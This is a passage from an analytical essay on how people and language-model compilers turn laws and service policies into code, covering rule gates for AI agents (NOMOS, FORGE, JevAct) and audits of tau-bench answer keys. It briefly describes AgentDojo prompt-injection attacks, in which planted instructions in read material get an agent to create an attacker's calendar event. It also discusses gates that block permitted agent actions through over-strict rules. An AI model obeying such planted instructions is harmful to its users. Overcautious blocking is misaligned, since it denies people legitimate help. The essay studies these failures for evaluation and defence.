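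The top of that range depends on how speed readings are counted as offences. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, but a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings. According to a passage quoted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or a whole run of them was one, and whether a longer spell of speeding was more serious.

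Some invented speed readings show how much depends on such choices. Suppose the limit is 55 mph, the figure *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) gives for the experiment. The sensor records 54, 56, 57, 55, 56, 61, 62, 58 and 54 mph at one-second intervals.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 6 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 2 |
| Each unbroken run above 60, which allows a 5 mph margin | 1 |
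| Each unbroken run above 55 that lasts at least five readings | 0 |

The first two programs both follow the letter of the law, but one issues three times as many tickets as the other. On Hart's account, a car doing 62 is in the core of the rule, and all the programmers could presumably agree that its driver was speeding. But the drafters had no reason to ask how many times the driver broke the rule, so they didn't specify how to count violations. The experiment is weaker evidence for Fuller's view that purpose matters even where the words look exact. The range covers all 52 programs, so we can't tell from it how much of the spread came from the different instructions and how much from different choices by programmers with the same instructions.

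In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote some laws on the unstated assumption that the police would enforce them with leniency and discretion. Officers are few and they ignore small offences. A machine that catches every offence therefore enforces a harsher law than the one drivers are used to, even if it applies the text exactly. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and somebody had to choose that length.

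Even the 30-day refund limit, which takes one line of code, requires choices like these. The developer has to decide whether the period starts at purchase or delivery, and whether a request on day 30 counts if the parcel comes back on day 33. A shop assistant might accept a return on the morning of day 31 without thinking of it as an exception. If the checker penalises that refund, it enforces the written policy more strictly than the company does.

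### How closely three coders agreed

Several governments and research groups now convert legislation into executable programs, a practice known as rules as code, which people used to treat as literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) note in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers now question the literal approach and treat coding as partly a matter of interpretation.

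Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, measured how much interpretations differ. Over two weeks, three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a programming language designed for legal norms. A coder in Turnip mostly defines "atoms", statements that can be true or false, such as "the purpose is research or study", and combines them into if-then rules. In the first week the three worked alone on the exceptions that let people use copyrighted works for study, criticism, parody and news reporting. Before encoding sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it in the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms.

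The researchers scored each pair of coders by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number the two had written. For example, coders with 60 and 40 atoms who had 10 in common would score 10/50, or 20%. The researchers then tidied the code by hand, including by standardising names and tenses, and scored it again.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
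|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The article's introduction describes the rise from 4.27% to 57.64% as greater similarity between "encoded rules", but the tables show that these figures are for atoms. This matters because a shared list of terms naturally makes people use the same terms. The rules, in which a coder states what follows from what, matched less than 40% of the time even after the meeting and the tidying.

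That figure probably overstates the disagreement about the law. It comes from comparing strings of text, and in Turnip a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two. Both versions give the same answer in every case, but their text doesn't match. One participant encoded an exclusion for computer programs with the word "not", while another wrote a general rule, an exception and a line giving the exception priority. The effect of the meeting is also uncertain, because there were only three participants and the sections differed each week. The speed-limit experiment used a better measure of disagreement, since it ran every program on the same facts and compared the results.

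Still, some of the differences affect what the law requires. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Two participants encoded these as obligations, but the third encoded them as ordinary statements, which removed the duty to consider them. Only one of the three printed rules includes how much of the work somebody copied. The other participants may have put that in a separate rule, though one of them labelled the printed rule as covering items (a) to (e). One participant merged "research or study" into a single atom, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

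### What programmers did with "undue hardship"

The participants in Witt and colleagues' experiment had legal training and knew that words such as "reasonable" needed care. Most of the participants in Escher, Bilik and colleagues' *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) were programmers without legal training. Fifteen teams had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that asks people about their debts and predicts whether bankruptcy will cancel them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

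According to the excerpt, bankruptcy doesn't cancel debts for fraud, child support and similar family obligations, or student loans. It does cancel student loans if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". This is a term of art, with a specialised legal meaning that a reader can't get from a dictionary. Most US courts apply the Brunner test, under which debtors must show that they couldn't maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Other courts use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

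None of the computer-science teams recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. Three found the Brunner test online but didn't use it, because they thought a faithful program should stick to the text.

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer-science teams | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that no student loan could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user decide | 6 | 0 |
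| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Replaced it with stricter, more definite conditions | 0 | 5 |
| Told the user to consult a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The program in the top row drops the clause, so everybody falls back under the general rule, as described earlier for exceptions. The two teams that borrowed a definition had searched for the phrase and found it in the Americans with Disabilities Act, which uses it for burdens on employers. They copied the language even though their program was about debtors. A developer who looks up "unused condition" and copies another retailer's definition would be making the same mistake.

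All the law students saw the ambiguity, but five of the six mixed teams hardened the clause. The students believed software needs sharp categories, so they chose the stricter test or reworded the tests to be more definite. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. One program asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but judges have allowed debtors small pleasures, such as a television or a pet.

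Escher and colleagues suggest that encoding may tend to make rules harsher, and they call for more research on this. Their own evidence comes from a single clause, an exception that benefits the debtor, so any narrowing of it hurts debtors. Hardening a clause that restricts the customer might instead help the customer. For example, "unused condition" could become "tags attached", which would allow the return of a jacket worn with its tags tucked in. The participants' reasons support a narrower prediction, that people who have to choose between two readings for a program will prefer the one with more definite conditions.

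### Errors in the part that looked exact

A common recommendation is to encode only laws with definite answers. Part of the bankruptcy excerpt tests this advice, since courts agree that a person's fraud debts, family obligations and student loans must each be considered separately. Only two of the 15 programs did this correctly, one from each type of team. Some programs stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned that a student loan might be cancelled. Several teams thought that fraudsters could escape their debts by enrolling in school. One pair of programmers noticed that this "doesn't seem right" but followed what they took the text to mean.

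The programmers had a sound intuition about the law's purpose but discarded it because they thought fidelity to the text required them to. Their reading was wrong, whereas in the speed limit case several programs could all be defensible. Disagreement between encoders can therefore come from an open question in the text or from a mistake, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct reading either, since the five mixed teams all moved "undue hardship" in the same direction and ended up stricter than the courts.

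Including a lawyer helped less than many scholars have assumed. The law students usually passed on what they knew in a written outline or flowchart, which often left gaps, such as what the program should do after a user answered "yes". The programmers treated this document as authoritative, even when their partners tried to correct it aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. The mixed team that got the structure right instead kept returning to the meaning of the law, and its law student learned enough about the code to write instructions as if-then statements.

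The programmers were also more confident. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists agreed that court clerks without legal training could use their program to decide real cases, compared with none of the six law students. The participants were students and recent graduates working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. A reward checker that one developer writes in an afternoon is closer to the experiment's conditions than to those of such companies.

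### Leaving a question for a person

A coder who recognises an open-textured term can leave it for a person to interpret. In Witt and colleagues' project, the coder creates an atom for the term and marks it with an asterisk in its description. For example, a news report may quote a copyrighted work if it includes "sufficient acknowledgement" of it. A person reads the report, consults the relevant cases and enters true or false for whether the acknowledgement is sufficient, and the program applies the rest of the rule. Coders can also choose cautious names, such as "potential copyright infringement", so that users don't mistake the output for a court's decision.

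This method keeps the standard open, but the asterisk is in text meant for human readers, so it doesn't prevent someone from entering "true" without checking anything. Witt and colleagues want a more robust way to flag such terms. The input also reduces a matter of degree to yes or no, and the quality of the answer depends on who gives it. Six of the computer-science teams in Escher and colleagues' study used a technically similar method, asking debtors whether repayment would cause them "undue hardship", but debtors were the least likely to know how courts use the phrase.

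Having reviewers answer these questions during training would cost about $8,500 per pass through the data, at an invented price of $5 per judgment and the earlier estimate of roughly 1,700 judgments, which assumes eight attempts at each conversation. A reviewer could decide whether a jacket is unused once per conversation, for a total of about $1,070, because the customer's situation is the same in all eight attempts. Deciding whether the agent made a "subjective recommendation" would still require a separate judgment for each attempt, because the answer depends on what the agent wrote.

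Discretion clauses need a different treatment, because there is no missing fact for a person to supply. Turnip has separate symbols for obligations [O], permissions [P] and prohibitions [F], and a coder can give one rule priority over another. A simplified version of the $50 certificate clause might look like this:

```
ban: customerComplains => [F]payCompensation
gesture: customerComplains & eligible & delayConfirmed & bookingChanged => [P]payCompensation
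gesture >> ban
```

The last line lets the permission override the ban when all the permission's conditions hold, so the agent can pay or not pay without breaking a rule. A formal language can therefore represent a discretion clause without hardening it, although grading against a single answer key, as in τ-bench, would still harden it.

### From statutes to service policies

Of these findings, the most relevant to service policies is that programmers make choices without noticing them. Many didn't think they were interpreting anything, and their programs ran without errors. The differences are easy to see when there are 15 or 52 programs to compare, but a company normally has one reward checker. If its developer counts the 30 days from purchase, there is no second program to compare that choice with, and the agent is trained on it as if it were the policy. A second developer could encode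 the policy independently, and the company could score the same conversations with both programs. This would reveal some of the choices, but not those that both developers made in the same way, as the mixed teams did.

Courts publicly interpret statutes but not service policies. Witt and colleagues could check the copyright code against decided cases, and Escher and colleagues could call the poverty line too strict because judges had already gone beyond it. For "extenuating circumstances," a retailer may have only its staff's past decisions, if it kept them and recorded the reasons. Without such a record, a developer can measure whether two encodings agree but not whether either is right.

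The coders of the Copyright Act had to guess how a judge would rule on new facts, because Australian courts can't give advice on what a statute means before there is an actual dispute. A developer encoding a company's policy can instead ask the company what it meant by a clause, and the company can rewrite the policy if it doesn't like the answer. But the developer has to realise that the clause needs clarifying, and none of the nine computer-science teams realised this about "undue hardship".

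## What policy-to-code compilers do with clauses they cannot express

In the coding experiments, people read the legal text and wrote the programs. In several recent systems, a language model does most of that work. It turns clauses of a written policy into small rules, and a program called a gate uses those rules to allow or block each tool call an agent proposes. Developers mostly build gates to protect live systems, but a gate's decisions can also score an agent in training, as in Yu's reward.

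### The route through NOMOS

Yu and colleagues print every rule that their compiler, NOMOS, produced and count what happened to the candidate rules during compilation. A finished rule has an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a predicate, and the policy sentence it came from. A predicate is a named yes-or-no test on recorded facts, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`.

There are only two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a "precondition" blocks the call until its predicate becomes true. If the necessary fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a forbidden rule lets it pass. Neither type can express that the agent may or must do something.

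A person writes the predicates before compilation starts. The three τ²-bench domains have 34 between them, each with code to evaluate it. The compiler then makes four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to turn the clauses into candidate rules of the form "block when this condition holds", with the condition taken from the fixed vocabulary. It does this five times, because the model's answers vary.
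3. RESOLVE compares each candidate with the list of available tools, repairs or rejects the ones that could not work, and keeps those that win a majority vote across the five samples.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every rejection and repair.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" is easy to compile. The model picks the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` and attaches it to the tool that changes flights. RESOLVE confirms that the tool exists and takes the reservation number the predicate needs, and the rule goes into the gate.

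Other clauses disappear in the second pass because no predicate fits them. "Extenuating circumstances" would need a predicate that someone had written and knew how to evaluate. Without one, the model can only propose nothing or use the nearest available predicate. The ban on "subjective recommendations" can't be expressed at all, because the gate checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes to the customer.

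The vote can also remove an ambiguous clause. If the model reads the clause one way in two of five samples, another way in two more, and finds no rule in the fifth, neither reading has a majority. The vote then drops the clause, although the disagreement was a good reason to ask the company what it meant. This probably happened rarely here, since the vote rejected only three airline candidates and one retail candidate.

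RESOLVE mostly checks whether a rule can function. In retail, the model turned "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate users. RESOLVE exempted those two, which left the clause's meaning intact. Another repair does change the meaning. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Some rules there checked for an unknown recipient but guarded tools with no recipient field, so they never blocked anything. The repair substitutes a broader predicate that checks every target of the call and drops the original's exemption for payees in the account's history. On the benchmark's Slack tasks, the repair cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the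 agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

A rule can pass every check and still differ from its clause. The telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, NOMOS compiled this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Rules can also be too weak. A clause in an AgentDojo travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for that title and those participants. The compiled rule tested only whether the user had asked for some change, so it allowed a planted event.

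### Ten rules from 79 candidates

NOMOS reduced 79 candidate airline rules to 10 and 53 candidate retail rules to 5. The five samples account for much of the drop, so these counts overstate how much of the policy the compiler discarded.

| What happened to the candidates | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed across five samples | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected as unworkable | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected in the vote | 3 | 1 |
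| Merged with a duplicate | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced as rules | 10 | 5 |

A clause that the model interprets the same way every time produces five candidates that merge into one rule, so even a perfect compiler would appear to lose four-fifths of its candidates. Merged candidates should count as surviving because the gate includes their content. By this count, 52 of 79 airline candidates (66%) and 50 of 53 retail candidates (94%) contributed to an enforced rule.

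The remaining 27 airline candidates also represent fewer than 27 lost clauses. RESOLVE rejected eight of them because their predicate uses an argument that the tool doesn't accept. Five of those eight attach the same insurance clause to the tool that changes flights, which is probably one mistake repeated in each sample.

The table leaves out any clause for which the model proposed nothing. Yu and colleagues report that candidates came from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some of the sections without candidates may hold only background information, but these counts are better evidence about dropped clauses than the survival rate is.

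Chance also affects which rules the compiler produces. When Yu and colleagues extracted candidate rules from the same two policies again for a separate test of the checks, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules instead of 10 and 5. A developer who compiles a policy once therefore trains on one of several possible versions of it.

### Comparison with 16 hand-written rules

Yu and colleagues also wrote 16 airline rules by hand to measure violations independently of the compiled set. They ran both sets on recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate. The hand-written rules blocked 234 calls, and the ten compiled rules blocked 228 of these and no others. In retail, where the hand-written set has 11 rules, the compiled rules blocked 153 of the 190 calls that the hand-written rules blocked, plus six others.

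So the smaller airline set missed little that the larger one caught. But this comparison weights each clause by how often the agent broke it. When the gate ran live, the rule requiring the customer's confirmation accounted for 61% of its 226 blocks. A compiler could drop a dozen rarely used clauses and still score well. Certificates barely affect these figures, since none of the ungated airline runs that passed their task included one.

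The two sets also share a mistake. The airline policy lets a passenger with a basic economy ticket upgrade the cabin while keeping the same flights. Both sets block every call to the flight-change tool for such a ticket, including upgrades, so comparing them could not reveal the error. Yu and colleagues found it when they gave a language model the full policy and asked it to review the gate's refusals. The mixed teams in the bankruptcy experiment had a similar problem with "undue hardship".

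The hand-written rules drop part of the confirmation clause and harden the rest. The clause requires the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before changing the database. The rules ignore the listing, because Yu and colleagues judged that a machine couldn't check it. They also require a separate "yes" for each change, although the policy can be read as letting one "yes" cover several changes that the agent has announced together. Of the ungated agent's airline changes, 66.3% broke the rules under the stricter reading and 36.8% under the looser one.

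### A second compiler, with the same airline policy

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that works from the same airline policy. A language model translates the policy into Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. FORGE blocks a call if the rules derive "deny" for it and lets the call through if they derive only "allow".

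FORGE treats two of the clauses above differently from NOMOS. It allows cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets, as the policy does. It also accepts a "yes" from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, without tying it to a particular reservation. Suppose a customer agrees to a cabin upgrade, and the agent makes the upgrade, then cancels a second booking without asking again. NOMOS would block the cancellation for lack of confirmation, but FORGE's confirmation rule would allow it. Neither program clearly matches what the airline meant. The programmers in the speed-limit experiment differed in much the same way.

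FORGE can also leave an evaluative term open until a case arises, because its Datalog rules can ask a language model a question about a text. Palumbo and colleagues use this in a system where a manager's agent asks an employee's personal agent when the employee is free. The reply may give times but not reasons. FORGE blocked the first reply because it mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed client pitch, and the second gave only times. FORGE thus gives a model the kind of question that Witt and colleagues' coders left for a person. Palumbo and colleagues warn that privacy is breached if the model overlooks a private detail, and that nobody yet knows how often this would happen under deliberate attack.

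### Questions, unknowns and critics

*Think Before You Act* presents JevAct, a system whose gate routinely combines code with questions to a second model. The code checks what the database records can establish, and the model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, with a probability for each answer. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or lower. If the question were whether a customer had reported damage "shortly after delivery", and the model put "yes" at 0.3, the refund would go through. In Hart's terms, the gate acts in the core and lets the agent decide in the penumbra. After two revisions of a flagged call, the agent's next proposal runs without a check.

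This is a sensible way to treat a vague threshold, but JevAct also discards some questions after compilation. It drops any question that the model answers with a confident "no" on more than 10% of a tool's development calls. This filter removed 17 of the 86 questions compiled from the airline policy. Its stated purpose is to remove questions that the evidence can't answer well, but it has no information about which calls were violations, so it could also remove questions about clauses that agents often break. That risk seems considerable, given how often Yu and colleagues' ungated agent broke the airline policy.

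JevAct has a second check, which covers hand-offs, when an agent transfers a customer to a person or says that nothing more can be done. It lists the steps the agent should have tried or ruled out first. The developers switched it off for the airline tasks because in offline tests it flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations that had otherwise succeeded. They kept it for telecom, where giving up too early is the main failure. All eight agents they tested on telecom improved, while the airline results were mixed.

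A gate could also return "unknown", a verdict that *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) allows for every rule alongside true and false. "Unknown" means only that the agent's work so far doesn't contain enough information, not that the rule is open-textured. A check on "shortly after delivery" returns "unknown" until the agent looks up the delivery date. Once the agent has found that the customer reported the damage on day nine, the check has all its inputs and has to return true or false, so somebody must have chosen a cut-off. Because an agent complies as long as no rule comes out false, a check that always returned "unknown" would have the same effect as dropping the clause.

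Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that fuzzy rules, such as "respond as soon as possible", and informal guidelines, such as "prioritize customer satisfaction", are harder to check. They still have a strong language model write code for each rule. On a safety benchmark with a vague policy, the resulting checks raised the agent's safety score from 48.8% to 58.3% but made the agent less helpful on tasks that it could have completed safely. Bhat and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to overly cautious checks. One clause warned against calling tools before obtaining "the necessary information", and a program that can't determine what is necessary will tend to require too much.

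They also prove that their method improves compliance under certain conditions, but the proof counts an agent as compliant whenever none of the checks detects a violation. It would therefore count an agent as compliant even if the agent turned a customer away because of a badly hardened clause.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate instructions into rules in Cedar, an access-control language, and two critics to improve the translation. The "hard" critic, which is ordinary software, checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic, another language model, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the source. Only the soft critic could notice that a discretion clause had become a ban. It is unclear whether the soft critic can block such rules, because in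 the paper's text the hard critic determines when the rules are good enough, while in the diagram both critics must approve.

Mondl and colleagues tested their compiler on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and Mondl and colleagues say their compiler covers more, but they give no count. Their evidence is that on ordinary tasks, with the earlier hand-coded protections already in place, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Wider coverage would produce a high figure, but so would rules that are stricter than the policy. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to compare a sample of the blocked calls with the policy text, as Yu and colleagues did.

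Zwerdling and colleagues' compiler works more like ordinary software development. According to Yu and colleagues, it writes guard code for each tool, and a language model invents examples of compliance and violation. The compiler turns these examples into tests and rewrites the code until it passes. A separate set of 61 hand-written tests then scores the result. The generated tests could settle a vague threshold by example, such as with one customer reporting damage on day six and another on day thirty, but the cut-off would depend on the examples the language model happened to invent.

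### Who hears about an omitted clause

A company can correct an omission only if somebody notices it. The systems differ a good deal in whether anyone would.

| System | What could reveal an omitted clause | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Report of rejected and repaired candidates | Clauses that produced no candidate |
| FORGE | Check that each relevant requirement has at least one rule | Clauses that a rule covers only in part |
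| interwhen | Optional human review of the specification | Rules that the policy only implies |
| Cedar compiler | Soft critic's comments, which go back to the generator | Whatever the critic overlooks |
| Zwerdling and colleagues' guards | A failed test | Clauses for which nobody wrote a test |
| JevAct | Count of dropped questions | Which of them expressed a real requirement |

FORGE has the most direct safeguard. Palumbo and colleagues say that a translator may leave out a clause, invent one or misstate a condition, so they run two checks before the gate goes live. The coverage check tests whether every relevant requirement has a rule. The faithfulness check, which Yu and colleagues call an entailment check, tests whether the source supports each rule. A failure can mean that the translation is wrong or that the policy is ambiguous, and either way somebody has to revise the rules before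 using them. Palumbo and colleagues don't say how often the checks fail. The coverage check may also miss discretion clauses, since "may offer a gesture" doesn't require anything.

Even so, FORGE's rules omit an exact clause. Both the airline and the retail policies require the agent to make only one tool call at a time. Palumbo and colleagues report that neither FORGE nor the benchmark's scoring enforces this, and that about 34% of the airline turns with tool calls contained more than one, with or without the gate. They also looked for unscored violations in 1,368 retail conversations run without FORGE. In 17 of them, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those still earned full reward.

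One version of interwhen writes a specification of the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, then writes the checks and proves that they match the specification. The proof can succeed even if the specification omits a clause or has "seven days" where the policy has "shortly after delivery". Bhat and colleagues note that a person still has to compare the specification with the policy. They name completeness, meaning that the checks catch every violation, as a limitation of their work, especially where a policy leaves rules implicit.

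Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that a clause their compiler misses is "silently unenforced", so they measure violations with separate, hand-written rules. In retail, they found that 21 of the 40 violations that got past the gate fell under two clauses the compiler had not encoded, one on where refunds go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written rules had also missed both clauses at first. Yu and colleagues added them only after a language model had reviewed a sample of calls and they had checked its disagreements against the records.

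### Three programs for the $50 certificate

None of the ten airline rules in NOMOS concerns compensation. One rule covers the tool that issues certificates, but it requires only the customer's confirmation. In the second extraction, the language model proposed a rule about eligibility for compensation, but it attached the rule to every tool instead of just the certificate tool, and RESOLVE rejected it. Without that rejection, the rule would have restricted flight bookings as well. RESOLVE was right to reject it, but no later step attached the rule to the certificate tool. The gate would therefore let an agent send a $200 certificate to a regular member in economy with no insurance, as long as the customer said "yes".

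FORGE does encode the clause. It blocks a certificate if the customer hasn't asked for compensation, or is a regular member without an eligible reservation. A certificate for a delay also requires an earlier change or cancellation, which is the strict reading of the phrase that Cao found ambiguous. In 600 airline runs with the gate on, 8 of the 93 blocked calls involved compensation that the agent had not properly checked or had offered out of order.

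A third program could make the certificate a duty. The three can be written as follows, where "conditions" means that the customer asked, is eligible, had a confirmed delay, and has changed or cancelled the booking:

```
Program A: no rule about certificates

Program B: certificate sent and not conditions          => violation
           certificate sent and amount != 50*passengers => violation

Program C: both rules of Program B, and
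           conditions and no certificate sent           => violation
```

Two customers, each travelling alone, had a confirmed delay, changed their booking and asked for compensation. One is a gold member. The other is a regular member in economy without insurance, and so does not qualify.

| Customer | Agent's action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold member | Sends $50 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
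| Gold member | Sends nothing | Pass | Pass | Violation |
| Regular member | Sends $50 | Pass | Violation | Violation |
| Regular member | Sends nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The programs disagree in the two middle rows. Under the written policy, an agent may decline to make a gesture to the gold member but may not make one to the regular member. Program A misses the violation when the agent makes a gesture to the regular member, and Program C wrongly flags the agent for declining to make one to the gold member. Program B gets both cases right. It is also the closest match to what Dworkin's analysis recommended, because it enforces the limits on the agent's discretion and treats both choices within them alike. An agent that never sent a certificate would have no violations under A or B, which matters once these verdicts become a training signal.

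A gate can run Program A or B but not the extra rule in C, because it acts only when the agent proposes a call, and an agent that ignores the gold member's request proposes nothing. To enforce a duty, a program has to check for missing actions at the end of the conversation, as τ-bench's answer keys do. Gates are therefore less likely than answer keys to turn "may" into "must". They typically err by leaving a discretion clause out, as NOMOS did, or by setting its limits incorrectly.

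The strongest version of interwhen goes beyond blocking and also checks that the agent has made all the calls the task needs. Bhat and colleagues also added rules after studying a few recorded runs, because they judged the telecom policy incomplete. The policy allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data to a customer's plan, but passing the task required exactly 2GB. With all the rules from the recorded runs, the agent's score in one setting rose from 42.1% to 71.1%. Unless the customers had asked for exactly 2GB, it is just as plausible that the policy was complete and the benchmark was stricter. In that case the new rule required something the policy only permitted, and the higher score partly reflects a better match with the answer key.

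Program C is also the most sensitive to the ambiguity that Cao found. If the gold member keeps the original booking, the conditions hold on the lenient reading but fail on the strict one. Under Program B, an agent that sends nothing is not penalised on either reading. Program C forbids the certificate on the strict reading and requires it on the lenient one, so a developer who picks the wrong reading penalises the correct action and rewards the incorrect one.

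## Audits of policy texts and answer keys

Readers can inspect a compiler's rules, but an answer key contains only the outcome an annotator chose, so they can't tell whether the annotator considered another reading of the policy. Several groups have checked τ-bench's keys against its policies. Cao started with the policies and looked for places where the text doesn't lead to a single correct action.

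### Seventeen loopholes in two policies

Cao calls a place in the policy a loophole if the text is silent, ambiguous or contradictory and a competent agent could justify more than one course of action from it. The remedy is clearer policy text or an answer key that accepts several outcomes. In an annotation conflict, the key contradicts the policy on every reading and needs to be replaced.

The first stage of the audit used only the text of the τ²-bench airline and retail policies. With some help from generative AI, Cao checked whether each clause covers the scenario, deals with edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and avoids unstated assumptions. A clause that failed any of these tests became a candidate loophole. In the second stage, Cao examined tasks that agents had failed. Cao counted a task as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous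 or silent, and a competent human agent could defensibly have made the same decision.

| Category | Example from the airline policy | Loopholes, both policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | Can the agent cancel and rebook a ticket that it may not modify? | 4 |
| Silence on an edge case | Can a customer who keeps the booking get a certificate for a delay? | 6 |
| Implicit precondition | When do "the last 24 hours" begin? | 4 |
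| Compositional ambiguity | Can a customer upgrade from basic economy and then change flights? | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | None that qualified | 0 |

Fifteen of the 17 loopholes are in the airline policy. The last category is empty because its only candidate, a clause on insurance, turned out to be an annotation conflict. The total depends on how loopholes are separated, since two of the 17 concern the same few words of the certificate clause. Cao's question about 24 hours is like the earlier one about when a 30-day refund period starts.

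The first stage found all 17 loopholes before Cao looked at any agent's run, so a developer could do the same before writing a reward checker. The second stage confirmed five of them, which account for all the affected tasks. The benchmark's tasks don't clearly test the other 12, but a training run with thousands of new simulated customers might.

### What the loopholes did to scores

GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each of the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times. Loopholes affected seven airline tasks and no retail tasks. The last column below is calculated from Cao's results for individual tasks and excludes Tasks 2 and 27, whose answer keys both require a certificate for a delayed flight.

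| Model | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 airline tasks | Affected tasks without 2 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 45% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 60% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 45% |

Without Tasks 2 and 27, Kimi and Mistral do better on the affected tasks than on the rest, so their whole penalty comes from one clause. GPT-5 still does much worse on the affected tasks. The penalty overstates the clause's effect on Kimi, because seven of its eight runs on those two tasks ended in tool errors or missing data.

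Cao also measured how much a model's four runs on the same task disagreed. If a model passes a share p of the runs, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when all four agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on affected tasks, 1.62 times the average of 0.068 on the others. A score that varies for the same agent on the same task is a noisy signal for training as well as testing.

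However, the comparison is somewhat biased. The second stage reviewed tasks that at least one run had failed, so a task that all 12 runs passed was unlikely to be placed in the affected group. These always-passed tasks raise the unaffected group's average score and lower its variance. The sample is also small. Each model has 28 runs on the affected tasks, but they cover only seven situations, and four runs scored against the same faulty key are not independent evidence.

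Cao argues that the affected tasks can't simply be harder, because GPT-5 lost the most on them and harder tasks should hurt the strongest model least. But an answer key that almost no model can match pushes every score towards zero, so the model that does best on other tasks loses the most. A plain error in the key would have the same effect as an ambiguous policy. Removing the seven tasks makes a modest difference across the whole airline benchmark, raising GPT-5's score from 60.0% to 64.5% and its lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 percentage points.

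### Why the retail tasks escaped

The retail policy has gaps too. It allows the agent to call certain tools only "once per order", with no rule on whether a failed attempt counts. But a successful change moves the order out of "pending" status, and the software then rejects further changes, so agents have little chance to act on different readings of the limit.

The airline tools are more permissive than the retail tools. The airline policy warns the agent twice that the API, the software behind the tools, doesn't check whether a customer is eligible. Cao counts 18 checks in the airline tools and 32 in the retail tools, although the airline policy is more complicated, with 24 conditional clauses compared with 13 in the retail policy. Cao proposes that an ambiguity affects scores only when the policy is too complex for the tools to enforce.

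The airline domain has both the more complex policy and the weaker checks, so comparing it with the retail domain can't show which factor matters. Cao suggests studying more domains or varying each factor separately. A simple start would be to remove the checks from the retail tools and rerun the same tasks.

Strict tools don't remove the interpretive choice either. According to Cao's catalogue, the retail software enforces "once" as one attempt. Whoever wrote the tool therefore hardened the clause, and the score can't show this because every agent faces the same restriction.

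### Task 27

In Task 27, a customer called Ethan Martin complains about a delayed flight on a booking for three passengers. He doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. In the answer key, the agent looks up his profile, sends him a $150 certificate and leaves the booking unchanged. This follows the lenient reading of the certificate clause. None of the 12 runs passed.

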